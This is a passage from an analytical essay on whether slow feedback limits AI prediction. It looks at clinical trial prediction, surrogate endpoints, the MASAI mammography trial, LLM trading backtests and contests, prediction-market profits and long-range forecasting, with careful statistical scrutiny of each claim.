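Confounding explains both results. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so those effects are less confounded with the reasons for the order. A doctor who gives potassium to a patient with a high potassium reading probably suspects that the reading is wrong, perhaps because the blood sample was damaged. The record includes the order and the normal reading that followed, but not the doctor's suspicion.

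When the researchers applied a standard statistical method to the same records, it did no better, estimating that insulin lowered the chance of a safe potassium reading by 11 points. So the problem seems to lie more in the records than in TWICE's design. *FlatASCEND* (2026) reports that a similar model, trained on public intensive-care records, also had mixed results. The model estimated the correct direction of effect for warfarin, steroids and diuretics, but drugs that raise blood pressure appeared to increase deaths, which its developers attribute to confounding.

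Lyu and colleagues also imitated two real trials. The ROSE trial found that giving a muscle-relaxing drug early made no difference to deaths from severe lung failure, and TWICE predicted the same. But no drug in either imitation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted death rate by more than 2.5 points, so the model's predictions would have matched almost any trial that found no effect. In the other trial, RECOVERY, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third (a ratio of 0.64). TWICE predicted a ratio of 0.95, and the two margins of error don't overlap. The imitation was imperfect because COVID-19 had to be identified from diagnoses that doctors coded at discharge, but a model that misses an effect that large can't yet guide treatment.

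### Matching the results of published trials

A model trained on healthier people seems to do much better. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) describe HealthFormer, which learned from detailed measurements of more than 15,000 volunteers. They simulated patient groups to match 41 comparisons from published trials, added the treatment to each simulated patient's record and compared the predicted change with the real one. HealthFormer predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 41 comparisons, and 30 of its predictions fell inside the trial's 95% interval.

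Getting the direction right was fairly easy, because most of the treatments were well known to lower blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar or weight. The comparison included no drugs with no effect or the opposite effect, which are the cases where TWICE failed. It also measured change from the start of treatment, which includes any change that would have happened anyway. In the LIFE trial, for example, blood pressure fell by 17.4% on losartan and HealthFormer predicted 15.0%, but it fell by almost the same amount on the comparison drug.

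HealthFormer sometimes got the size of an effect badly wrong. It predicted that rosuvastatin would lower LDL cholesterol by 25%, but the drop in the trial was 46%. It predicted a 10.1% fall in blood pressure on ramipril, about four times the actual 2.4%. Lutsker and colleagues think the model underestimates the effects of strong treatments because few of the volunteers took them and its code for statins doesn't distinguish high doses from moderate ones. They say HealthFormer learns associations and that its predictions don't prove cause and effect.

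Using AI to replace some of the patients in a trial is risky for the same reason. *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effect from original RCTs* (2025) reports an experiment with two trials in which general-purpose AI generated extra untreated patients. The estimated effects were up to twice as large as the real ones, and some had the wrong sign.

### Predicting the results of trials

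Another approach is to learn from trials themselves, where random assignment has removed the confounding. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set up a contest to predict the results of drug trials that had no public results when the predictions were due. Most questions are about whether the treatment will do significantly better than the comparison on some measure, and others are about whether the trial will meet a stated goal, or endpoint.

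A company may mention a trial's result in a financial statement years before it appears in the official registry, so making sure that no result was public took a lot of work. Wang and colleagues had two language models search for early results of each trial, then searched the web and medical databases separately. People then spent two to four hours checking each of 50 trials that had passed, and found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

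The table shows balanced accuracy for trials with no public results before the end of August 2025. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing gives 50%. The random forest and the neural network are simple methods trained on about 7,300 older trials.

| Method | Treatment better than comparison? | Endpoint met? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.6% | 66.5% |
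| Small neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shown similar past trials | 74.1% | 62.7% |

The general models did better than the simple methods on the treatment questions, as they had in an earlier round. Wang and colleagues emphasise how well the simple methods hold up, which is true of the endpoint questions, but those are much less common. None of these gaps is very certain, because the round contained only 240 trials. If each trial counts once, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

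The earlier round also shows that leakage is hard to detect from scores alone. Opus 4.5 scored 80% on that round's endpoint questions and 58% on the later round's. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training data included some of the earlier results, because the data extended past that round's cutoff. But GPT-5, which they don't suspect of leakage, fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%. Most of the drop probably came from harder questions or from chance, since each round had fewer than 150 endpoint questions.

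Both rounds used past trials. The contest's first live round accepted predictions until 31 May 2026, with results due in September.

Other systems have scored higher on different tasks. *Biological rationales from language models enable leakage-resistant forecasts of target-indication success* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether aiming a drug at a particular gene will work against a particular disease. It had an AUROC of 0.883 on 1,696 past cases. A language model summarises the genetic evidence for each case, and its training data may have included reports of the drugs that succeeded, so Zhang and colleagues also assembled 765 cases from after its training cutoff. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes an older model that predicted drug approvals with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. Its most useful inputs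 included the company's history and earlier approvals, which suggests that a model can predict success with little information about what the drug does.

### Hiding the drug from the model

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested that possibility by removing every mention of the treatment. Koyun collected 9,996 comparisons between a treatment and an alternative from 7,207 completed trials, then had each model predict the size of the difference twice, with the treatment shown and with it hidden. The measure of what a model gains from knowing the drug is

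skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown) / (squared error with the drug hidden)

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did best. Its error was lower than that of a baseline that always predicts the average effect, by 46% with the drug hidden and 57% with the drug shown. Its skill is therefore 1 − 0.43/0.54, or 0.20 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.31). Most of Sonnet's apparent knowledge of treatment effects came from parts of the trial's description other than the drug, such as the disease, the measure and the type of comparison.

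A conventional model trained only on earlier trials in the registry did worse when its inputs included the drug, with a skill of −0.12. Two smaller language models scored 0.08, about the smallest skill the test could detect. Even with the unavoidable error from the limited number of patients in each trial, Sonnet could still have reached a skill of 0.82. So chance in the trials' results doesn't explain the low scores, although biology may be unpredictable in ways this calculation leaves out.

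Further tests suggest that Sonnet's predictions draw on knowledge about drugs. When Koyun swapped the treatment and the comparison, Sonnet's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. Replacing the real drug with an unrelated one made the predictions worse than hiding the drug did. The score of 0.20 is probably too low, because a smaller model could correctly identify the type of drug 45% of the time from the description that remained after the name was hidden.

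However, memory could have raised Sonnet's score, because none of the yes-or-no trials in the test came after its training cutoff. Koyun could check for this only with Meta's older Llama 3.1, on 152 trials that it can't have known about. Its skill on those trials was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether memory made a difference.

Neither Koyun nor Wang and colleagues compared AI with doctors, and Koyun cites earlier studies in which experts forecast only modestly well. Treatment effects may be easier to predict outside medicine. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that language models' forecasts of economics experiments, based only on the registered plans, are generally very accurate.

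### Substitutes for slow outcomes

Trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink instead of how long people live. A surrogate could also give an AI system a quick reward, which would remove much of the delay if the surrogate were reliable.

Recurrence in colon cancer is one substitute outcome that proved reliable. In 2005, Daniel Sargent and colleagues pooled 18 trials with about 20,900 patients who had had surgery. They found that a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence at three years closely matched its effect on overall survival at five, so researchers could save two years per trial. Most recurrences came within three years, and most of those patients died before the five-year mark, so preventing a recurrence usually prevented a death.

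Tumour shrinkage misled doctors about bevacizumab, a drug that restricts a tumour's blood supply. In a trial of 722 people with advanced breast cancer, tumours shrank in 37% of those who took it with chemotherapy and 21% of those who had chemotherapy alone. The drug also doubled the time before the cancer grew, from about six months to twelve. But patients lived for 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. American regulators approved it for breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew the approval in 2011, after further trials found smaller delays in growth and no clear gain in survival.

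People whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but that alone doesn't make shrinkage a good substitute for survival. A good substitute has to reflect the treatment's whole effect on survival, including any harm unrelated to tumour size. An AI that designed drugs and was rewarded for tumour shrinkage would have counted bevacizumab as a success.

Searching through many drugs makes this worse. Suppose a drug's score on the substitute measure is the sum of a part that helps survival and a part that doesn't, and that the two parts vary equally from drug to drug. If an AI picks the highest scorer from thousands of candidates, only about half of that drug's lead over the average will come from the part that helps survival. The more candidates the AI scores, the larger the useless part of the winning score becomes.

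A substitute outcome also doesn't remove the wait entirely. Sargent's team could check theirs only because 18 trials had already followed patients for years. Those trials included 20,900 patients but supplied only 18 comparisons for the check. A new type of drug, or better care that lets patients live longer after the cancer returns, may break the link between the substitute and the slow outcome, and researchers would then have to wait for the slow outcome again.

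### The MASAI trial

Proving that an AI system helps can take much longer than building it, as breast screening shows. The Swedish MASAI trial used a system that developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 breast scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. They could use archived scans, so they didn't have to wait for new cancers to appear.

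The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the system gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

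Some benefits were visible early. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and a later analysis found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers without more false alarms. But cancer detection is a surrogate endpoint. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and a system could find many of those while missing dangerous ones.

The main endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), the trial's report in *The Lancet*, defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. The trial's non-inferiority design tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than the usual method by more than a margin set in advance.

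HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial's final result, published on 31 January 2026, was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 73.8% of all cancers without AI and a larger share with it, and epocrates reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

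AusDoc's headline says that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, but the trial can't establish that. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with the usual method. The ratio is 0.88, but because the counts are small, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening could have produced somewhat more interval cancers than the usual method. The result does support using AI to save radiologists' time without a serious loss of safety.

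A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction would need about 590,000 women in each group. Such a trial would be hard to run even if every interval cancer appeared the day after screening. Interval cancers are also a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to count.

Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final result. Meanwhile, the developers could keep improving the system with archived scans, but the trial's evidence applies to the version it used, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Regulators and hospitals have to decide how much of that evidence carries over to newer versions.

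### How much of the difficulty is delay?

TWICE's mistaken predictions about potassium cover only the next four hours, so slow feedback can't be their cause. The same model predicts well whether a patient will need a ventilator within a day. The records don't show how each patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get, or why the doctor chose the one they got, and getting every result immediately wouldn't supply either.

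Koyun's registry model could learn from fair comparisons without waiting for results, because the trials were already over. Prediction was still difficult because a few thousand trials were spread over a great many drugs and diseases. Only 246 of the 878 yes-or-no comparisons in the test had an earlier trial of the same drug against the same kind of alternative, and using those earlier results didn't improve the predictions. Sonnet probably did better because its training text covered pharmacology, which the registry doesn't contain.

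These results fit the data-abundance account if "data" means fair comparisons and not just patient records. They don't fit the strict feedback-loop account, because TWICE's successes and failures came at similarly short lags.

Delay does contribute to the shortage of trials, because following patients for years costs money. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the trials supporting new American drug approvals cost a median of $19 million each. At that price, the 384 trial outcomes needed to tell two similarly accurate forecasters apart would cost about $7.3 billion. Faster outcomes would make trials cheaper, but companies would still have to recruit patients, make the drugs and treat people safely.

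The wait matters most for proving that a treatment or an AI system works, since an archive can't supply the results of a trial nobody has run. Researchers could use existing data to test whether the wait also makes effects harder to predict. Koyun's collection records when each trial measured its endpoint, so they could compare a model's skill at predicting four-week and five-year results for similar drugs.

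## Investment returns and prediction markets

Investors get quick feedback. Someone who buys a share on Monday can check its price on Tuesday, and databases hold decades of daily prices for thousands of companies. The strict feedback-loop account and the data-abundance account therefore both predict that AI will be good at short-term trading. But investment skill is hard to learn and even harder to prove, because each day's result carries very little information and other investors compete for the same profits.

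### Why it takes sixteen years to prove skill

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats cash by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

To rule out luck, researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2, meaning that the average is twice its standard error. After *T* years the standard error is 16%/√*T*, so

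t = 8 / (16/√*T*) = 0.5 × √*T*

This reaches 2 when *T* is (2/0.5)², or 16 years. Even then, a strategy this good has only a 50% chance of passing the test. It needs about 32 years for an 80% chance.

Checking the results every day doesn't shorten the wait. With 252 trading days a year, the daily Sharpe ratio is 0.5/√252, or about 0.03, and reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes about 4,000 trading days, which is 16 years again. If all gains and losses were the same size, this strategy would win on 51.6% of days, so a model trained on each day's profit would be learning from something close to a coin toss. By Wei's criteria, daily returns are fast but very noisy.

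Making more independent bets shortens the wait. Sixteen unrelated strategies, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, have a combined ratio of 2, so one year is enough to test them. A firm that makes thousands of loosely related trades a day can find out fairly soon whether its methods work, while an investor who holds shares in five companies for years may never find out.

### How competition erodes a pattern

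Suppose researchers discover that shares usually rise by 2% in the month after a company reports surprisingly high profits. Traders who hear about this will buy as soon as the profits are announced, which pushes the price up on the first day and leaves little to gain over the rest of the month. The old pattern is still in the historical price data, so a model trained on that data will learn a rule that no longer makes money. Hospital records don't have this problem, because heart disease doesn't change when somebody learns to predict it.

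In pairs trading, for example, a trader picks two shares that usually move together, waits until their prices diverge, then buys the cheaper one and bets against the other. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that one team tested the method on 40 years of daily prices, and a later team extended the test to 48 years and found that the method's profits had declined.

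The extreme version of this idea is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can regularly profit from it. A weaker version is enough to make learning difficult. If a pattern gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 but lasts only five years, its expected t-statistic when it disappears is 1.1. Traders could have made money from it without anyone being able to rule out luck. This is close to the adversarial case that Joulani and colleagues analysed, where the learner may learn little about new outcomes from old ones.

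### Trading backtests over longer periods

Many developers have built trading systems around language models and reported large profits in backtests, but these tests often covered few companies and short periods. TradingAgents was tested on three companies over three months, and FinMem on five over six months. The companies also tended to be famous ones, such as Tesla and Amazon, whose fame comes partly from how well their shares did.

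Li and colleagues first repeated one of these tests, covering October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares. When Li and colleagues ran it, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results still beat holding the shares, which lost 20%, but the result depends a lot on details that should hardly matter.

They then tested FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. At each stage they chose shares from the S&P 500 index as it stood at the time, including companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. The table gives Sharpe ratios for two ways of choosing shares. "Buy and hold" means buying a share and keeping it, and ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values.

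| Method | Five random shares | Shares with strong recent returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.315 | 0.384 |
| ARIMA | 0.255 | 0.542 |
| FinAgent | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| FinMem | −0.253 | 0.025 |

Both language-model systems did worse than buying and holding, and Li and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. The systems were too cautious in years when the market rose by 20% or more, and lost heavily in years when it fell by 20% or more. FinMem also traded far too often, and spent five to nine times as large a share of its money on commission as FinAgent did.

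The evidence that the systems have no skill at all is weaker. Li and colleagues estimated each system's alpha, the part of its return that overall market movements don't explain. FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% when it traded shares with strong recent returns, but the p-value was 0.345, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −7% to 20%. Two decades of data couldn't distinguish this alpha from zero, even though an advantage that large would make an investor rich.

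The underlying models are also old and much less capable than the best systems of 2026. The backtests show that early claims of large profits were unreliable, but not what a current model could do.

### Economic data that models remember

Testing a newer model on the same two decades would raise a different problem, because the model may have memorised what happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. For dates before its training cutoff, the model often gave the figures almost exactly. Neither hiding identifying details nor telling the model to respect a historical cutoff prevented this.

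*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study which found that models' recall of when economic figures came out was only approximate, and sometimes wrong by several days. Even an error this small matters in a trading backtest, because a model could act on an inflation figure before its release.

Memory should have helped FinMem and FinAgent, since nearly all of the 2004–2024 test period came before GPT-4o's stated cutoff. They still did badly, so they apparently made little use of what the model remembered. A profitable backtest would be much harder to interpret, because memory could explain the profit. *Detecting Lookahead Bias* proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy comes from memorisation, but results from trading after the cutoff, on prices nobody has yet seen, are easier to trust.

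### Live contests

The start-up Nof1 gave AI models real money to trade in a live contest called Alpha Arena. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports on four competitions. In each one, eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks, starting with $10,000 apiece. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. In an earlier season in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 each, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics. Two made money, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than half of theirs.

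Two weeks is far too short to identify a good trader, so winning a single contest is almost no evidence of skill. Someone with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would still lose money in about 46% of two-week contests.

The losses are more informative. A trader who guessed at random and paid no costs should make money about half the time. If the 32 results were independent, the chance of six or fewer profits would be about 1 in 3,700. They weren't independent, because the models traded similar shares and one bad week could hurt most of them. But such heavy losses probably also reflect bad trading habits. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says the models mistime their trades, bet the wrong amounts and trade too often. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418, or about 140 a trading day. At $0.99 an order, the minimum fee that Li and colleagues assumed in their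 backtests, that many trades would cost 14% of a $10,000 stake.

A better scaffold could correct some of these habits, and Azhang thinks models need one to have any chance of making money. The contests are therefore better evidence of how language models trade with little help than of how well the best system built around them could trade.

Other contests had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Business Standard also notes that most professionally managed funds fail to beat the market, so poor trading results don't show that AI is worse than people.

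AI does better at predicting companies' earnings, according to the same report. Predicting earnings doesn't require an advantage over other investors. If everybody expects a company's profits to double, a model can correctly predict that they will, but the share price already reflects that expectation, so buying the shares may earn nothing extra.

### From $35 to $1.9 million

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens. A contract that costs 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%, and a trader who thinks the true probability is 60% can buy it and expect to profit.

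The Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Hürriyet Daily News identifies him as the company's co-founder Theo Summer and says he used AI tools. He has an interest in publicising the result because Preseen sells forecasts.

Luck could explain Summer's return. If prices on an exchange match the true probabilities, a trader's chance of multiplying a stake by *N* is at most 1 in *N*, whatever the strategy. Summer multiplied his by about 55,000. If 55,000 people had each staked $35 and kept making bold bets until they reached $1.94 million or lost everything, luck alone could have produced about one winner like him. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so an extraordinary return somewhere on these sites isn't surprising.

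Far fewer people have tried it with a serious AI forecasting system. If a thousand had, the chance of even one succeeding by luck would be below 2%. Summer's system therefore probably did find mispriced contracts, although nobody knows how many people tried, and reporters are unlikely to hear from those who lost their $35.

The profit doesn't show that the system could beat the best forecasters, because many of the people it traded against were probably amateurs. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the trader, whom Scott Alexander doesn't name, also said he couldn't multiply his money by as much again. His AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, he said, and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. The trader's co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate these exchanges, which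 might leave little chance of a profit for ordinary traders who lack expensive tools.

FutureSearch's gain is much smaller. According to the Hindustan Times, its portfolio on Kalshi started at $100,000 and grew by 6% between June and September 2026. How impressive that is depends on the bets. If, hypothetically, the company made fifty unrelated bets of $2,000 each at even odds and had no skill, its profit would have a standard deviation of about $14,000, and it would gain $6,000 or more about one time in three.

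Alexander also reports that FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, whose returns should not depend on whether the market as a whole rises or falls. He believes the claim but says the result could be luck. Judging that would require knowing how long the company had been trading and how much its returns varied.

### Beating the price without being more accurate

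A trader can profit from a market without being more accurate than its prices overall. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a test of an AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market with many traders, where obvious errors should be rare. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market alone.

Averaging a market's forecasts with an AI's can beat both when the two make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen, and the market gave them 90% and 50% while the AI gave them 50% and 85%. Their average Brier scores are 0.130 and 0.136, so the market is slightly ahead. The averaged forecasts, 70% and 67.5%, score 0.098. In this example, the AI's forecast for the second event contained information the price did not reflect.

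A small improvement in accuracy may not make a trader money, because the trader has to pay fees and buying a cheap contract raises its price.

### Forecasting American interest rates

The Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions are a harder test because professional investors trade on them constantly. The Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters in a backtest of these decisions starting in November 2024. According to a summary from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, the newspaper tried to prevent leakage by controlling for the model's knowledge cutoff. The AI relied on market prices and was only as accurate as they were.

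The superforecasters did better than both the markets and the AI. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a while. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times comparison, which found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025.

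But decisions like the one in September 2025 are poor evidence of skill. If the market's probability was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064. If the Fed had surprised everybody, their score would have been worse by 0.154, enough to cancel the advantage from 24 such meetings, or three years' worth. The Fed held 13 scheduled meetings from November 2024 to April 2026. Even if 92% were the correct probability every time, somebody who always said 100% would have about a one in three chance of being right at all 13 and appearing to beat the market.

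One meeting can decide other comparisons too. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper that found Kalshi's forecasts of Fed decisions had a perfect record over the period studied. Much of Kalshi's advantage came from September 2024, the only time the other forecasters were wrong, when its prices correctly favoured an unusually large cut of half a percentage point. Good Judgment has also claimed a win over Polymarket, in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, based on 25 central bank meetings. The superforecasters' record over several years suggests that skilled people can improve on market prices here, but with only a few dozen meetings, chance could explain much of the difference.

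### New ventures without a market price

AI did much better on a business question for which no market had already set a price. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, would raise the most money. The projects started after the models' training cutoffs, and everyone made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while fundraising was still under way.

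For each project, models and people read the same summary of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the amount raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and ranked the projects by their number of wins. The human participants were 346 managers, who each compared three pairs, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

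| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Luck is also more likely to explain the top score among about twenty models than among three people. But the average correlation across 19 models was 0.51, slightly above the best investor's, so the models' performance doesn't depend on one lucky model. In a second test on 26 projects, without human forecasters, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, though most models that did well in the first test did well again.

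Investors care more about finding the few big successes than about the whole ranking, and the managers looked much better on this measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. But this comparison depends heavily on one project that raised $482,000, about 41% of the top five's total. Anybody who left it out could reach at most 59%.

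The human comparison group could have been stronger. The three investors were students or recent graduates, although they had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. They also ranked all the projects at once, while the models made hundreds of separate comparisons. Raising money on Kickstarter also isn't the same as building a profitable company. A venture investor may wait ten years to learn whether a company has become profitable, whereas these campaigns ended within weeks.

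A model can predict a product's fundraising well if it judges the product's appeal better than most people do, but to profit from trading shares, it has to use information that the price doesn't already reflect.

### How the four accounts fared

Under the strict feedback-loop account, AI should do better over short holding periods than over long ones. Models lost money over two weeks in Alpha Arena despite almost continuous feedback, so fast feedback alone is not enough. None of the trading tests compared AI with the same investors over both short and long periods, as a direct test of the prediction would require. Fast, frequent trading may still be easier to learn, but the arithmetic of the Sharpe ratio suggests that the number of independent bets would explain this at least as well as the short wait for results.

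The data-abundance account fits the share results poorly if decades of prices count as abundant data. Its defenders can reasonably reply that most of those prices are noise or describe patterns that traders have since removed. But this changes the theory, because the amount of data then predicts success only if somebody first works out how much of it is still useful. Kickstarter is less of a problem because, although there was little information about each project, the models may have learned from descriptions of thousands of similar products.

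According to the task-horizon account, AI should have done well with both the crowdfunding projects and the trading contests, since analysing a project or a share takes a person hours at most. That prediction held for the projects but not for the trading contests, because the length of the work doesn't reflect how hard it is to outdo other traders.

Narayanan and Kapoor's uncertainty-ceiling account, if extended to investment, predicts that AI won't gain a lasting lead over trained investors. The results on shares are consistent with this but hardly test it, because trained investors didn't compete in the backtests or in Alpha Arena. Summer's profit shows that Kalshi's prices were far from perfect, at least for a while. If he is right that the easy money has gone, the profits will shrink even as the forecasts improve.

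Profit is a poor measure of what AI can do, because an AI trader could improve every year and still make less money each time. Veselovsky says hedge funds are among the first customers for AI forecasts. Once their trades have moved the prices, a system needs to be better than theirs to earn anything.

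## Forecasts that settle after years, or never

A doctor estimating a patient's ten-year risk of a stroke can use the records of earlier patients whose ten years have already passed. Someone estimating in 2026 whether Saudi Arabia will have nuclear weapons by 2051 faces a longer wait and has almost no comparable cases to learn from. If delay holds AI back anywhere, it should be on questions like this, where there are too few past cases to make up for the wait.

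### Why old forecasts give so little practice

People have long made forecasts about the distant future, but few are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. Because the forecast gave no probability or margin of error, a reader could call it a hit or a miss. Open Philanthropy adds that the information needed to check a forecast may be secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected by the time the forecast comes due.

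Testing a current model on old questions doesn't work either, because the answers are already in its training data. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a test of two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models that used only the question, event and end date of past Polymarket markets. Both models labeled the outcomes of most of the markets as known, and they were right in 97.9% and 98.8% of those cases.

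The supply of events too recent to appear in a new model's training data is also shrinking. Paleka and colleagues point out that companies now release models sooner after that data ends, and warn that success with short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones.

Practice on short-term questions may even teach the wrong habits. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than they seem to. That works well for forecasts about next month, but something with a 1% chance of changing each month has a 91% chance of changing at least once in twenty years.

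### AI accuracy by time remaining

The best data on how AI accuracy varies with time come from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks models about events on the exchange Kalshi at several points before they settle. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared the models with market prices on 1,367 events. Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was still some way off. The market was more accurate close to settlement because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

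This is the opposite of what the strict feedback-loop account predicts, but the forecasts were short-range. Sport made up 76% of the events. OpenAI released GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models Yang and colleagues highlight, in August 2025, and every event had settled by 11 October, so it can't have forecast anything more than about two months ahead. Its overall lead over the market (a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187) was also well within the margin of error.

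The models' deficit near settlement probably reflects how the benchmark works more than how well they reason. All of them got their news from the same search program. They also saw recent market prices, so a model could have roughly matched the market by copying those prices.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the OpenForecaster paper, reports that accuracy fell gradually across test questions that settled from May to August 2025, for both trained and untrained models. The result has no human or market comparison, so it doesn't show that AI falls behind on questions that take longer to settle. Later questions may have been harder for everyone, and the models' knowledge was also more out of date for them.

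There seems to be no direct evidence for the view, held by some, that humans will keep an advantage over AI in long-range forecasting. The closest evidence is a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which, according to the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This shows that some people keep their skill over longer periods than others, but the study didn't include AI. AI has since drawn roughly level with superforecasters on questions that settle within weeks or months, but there is no record of both forecasting the same questions over several years.

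Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, could provide a future comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side. It lets readers filter the forecasts by how far ahead they look but doesn't report accuracy by time span. The forecasters also answered at different times. Mantic's AI finished on 16 June and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so the Metaculus community had eight more weeks of news.

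### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

The only systematic evidence on forecasts over decades is about people. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

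The researchers chose subjects that change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) reports how well the forecasts separated the cases that happened from those that didn't. The table shows this as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
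|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

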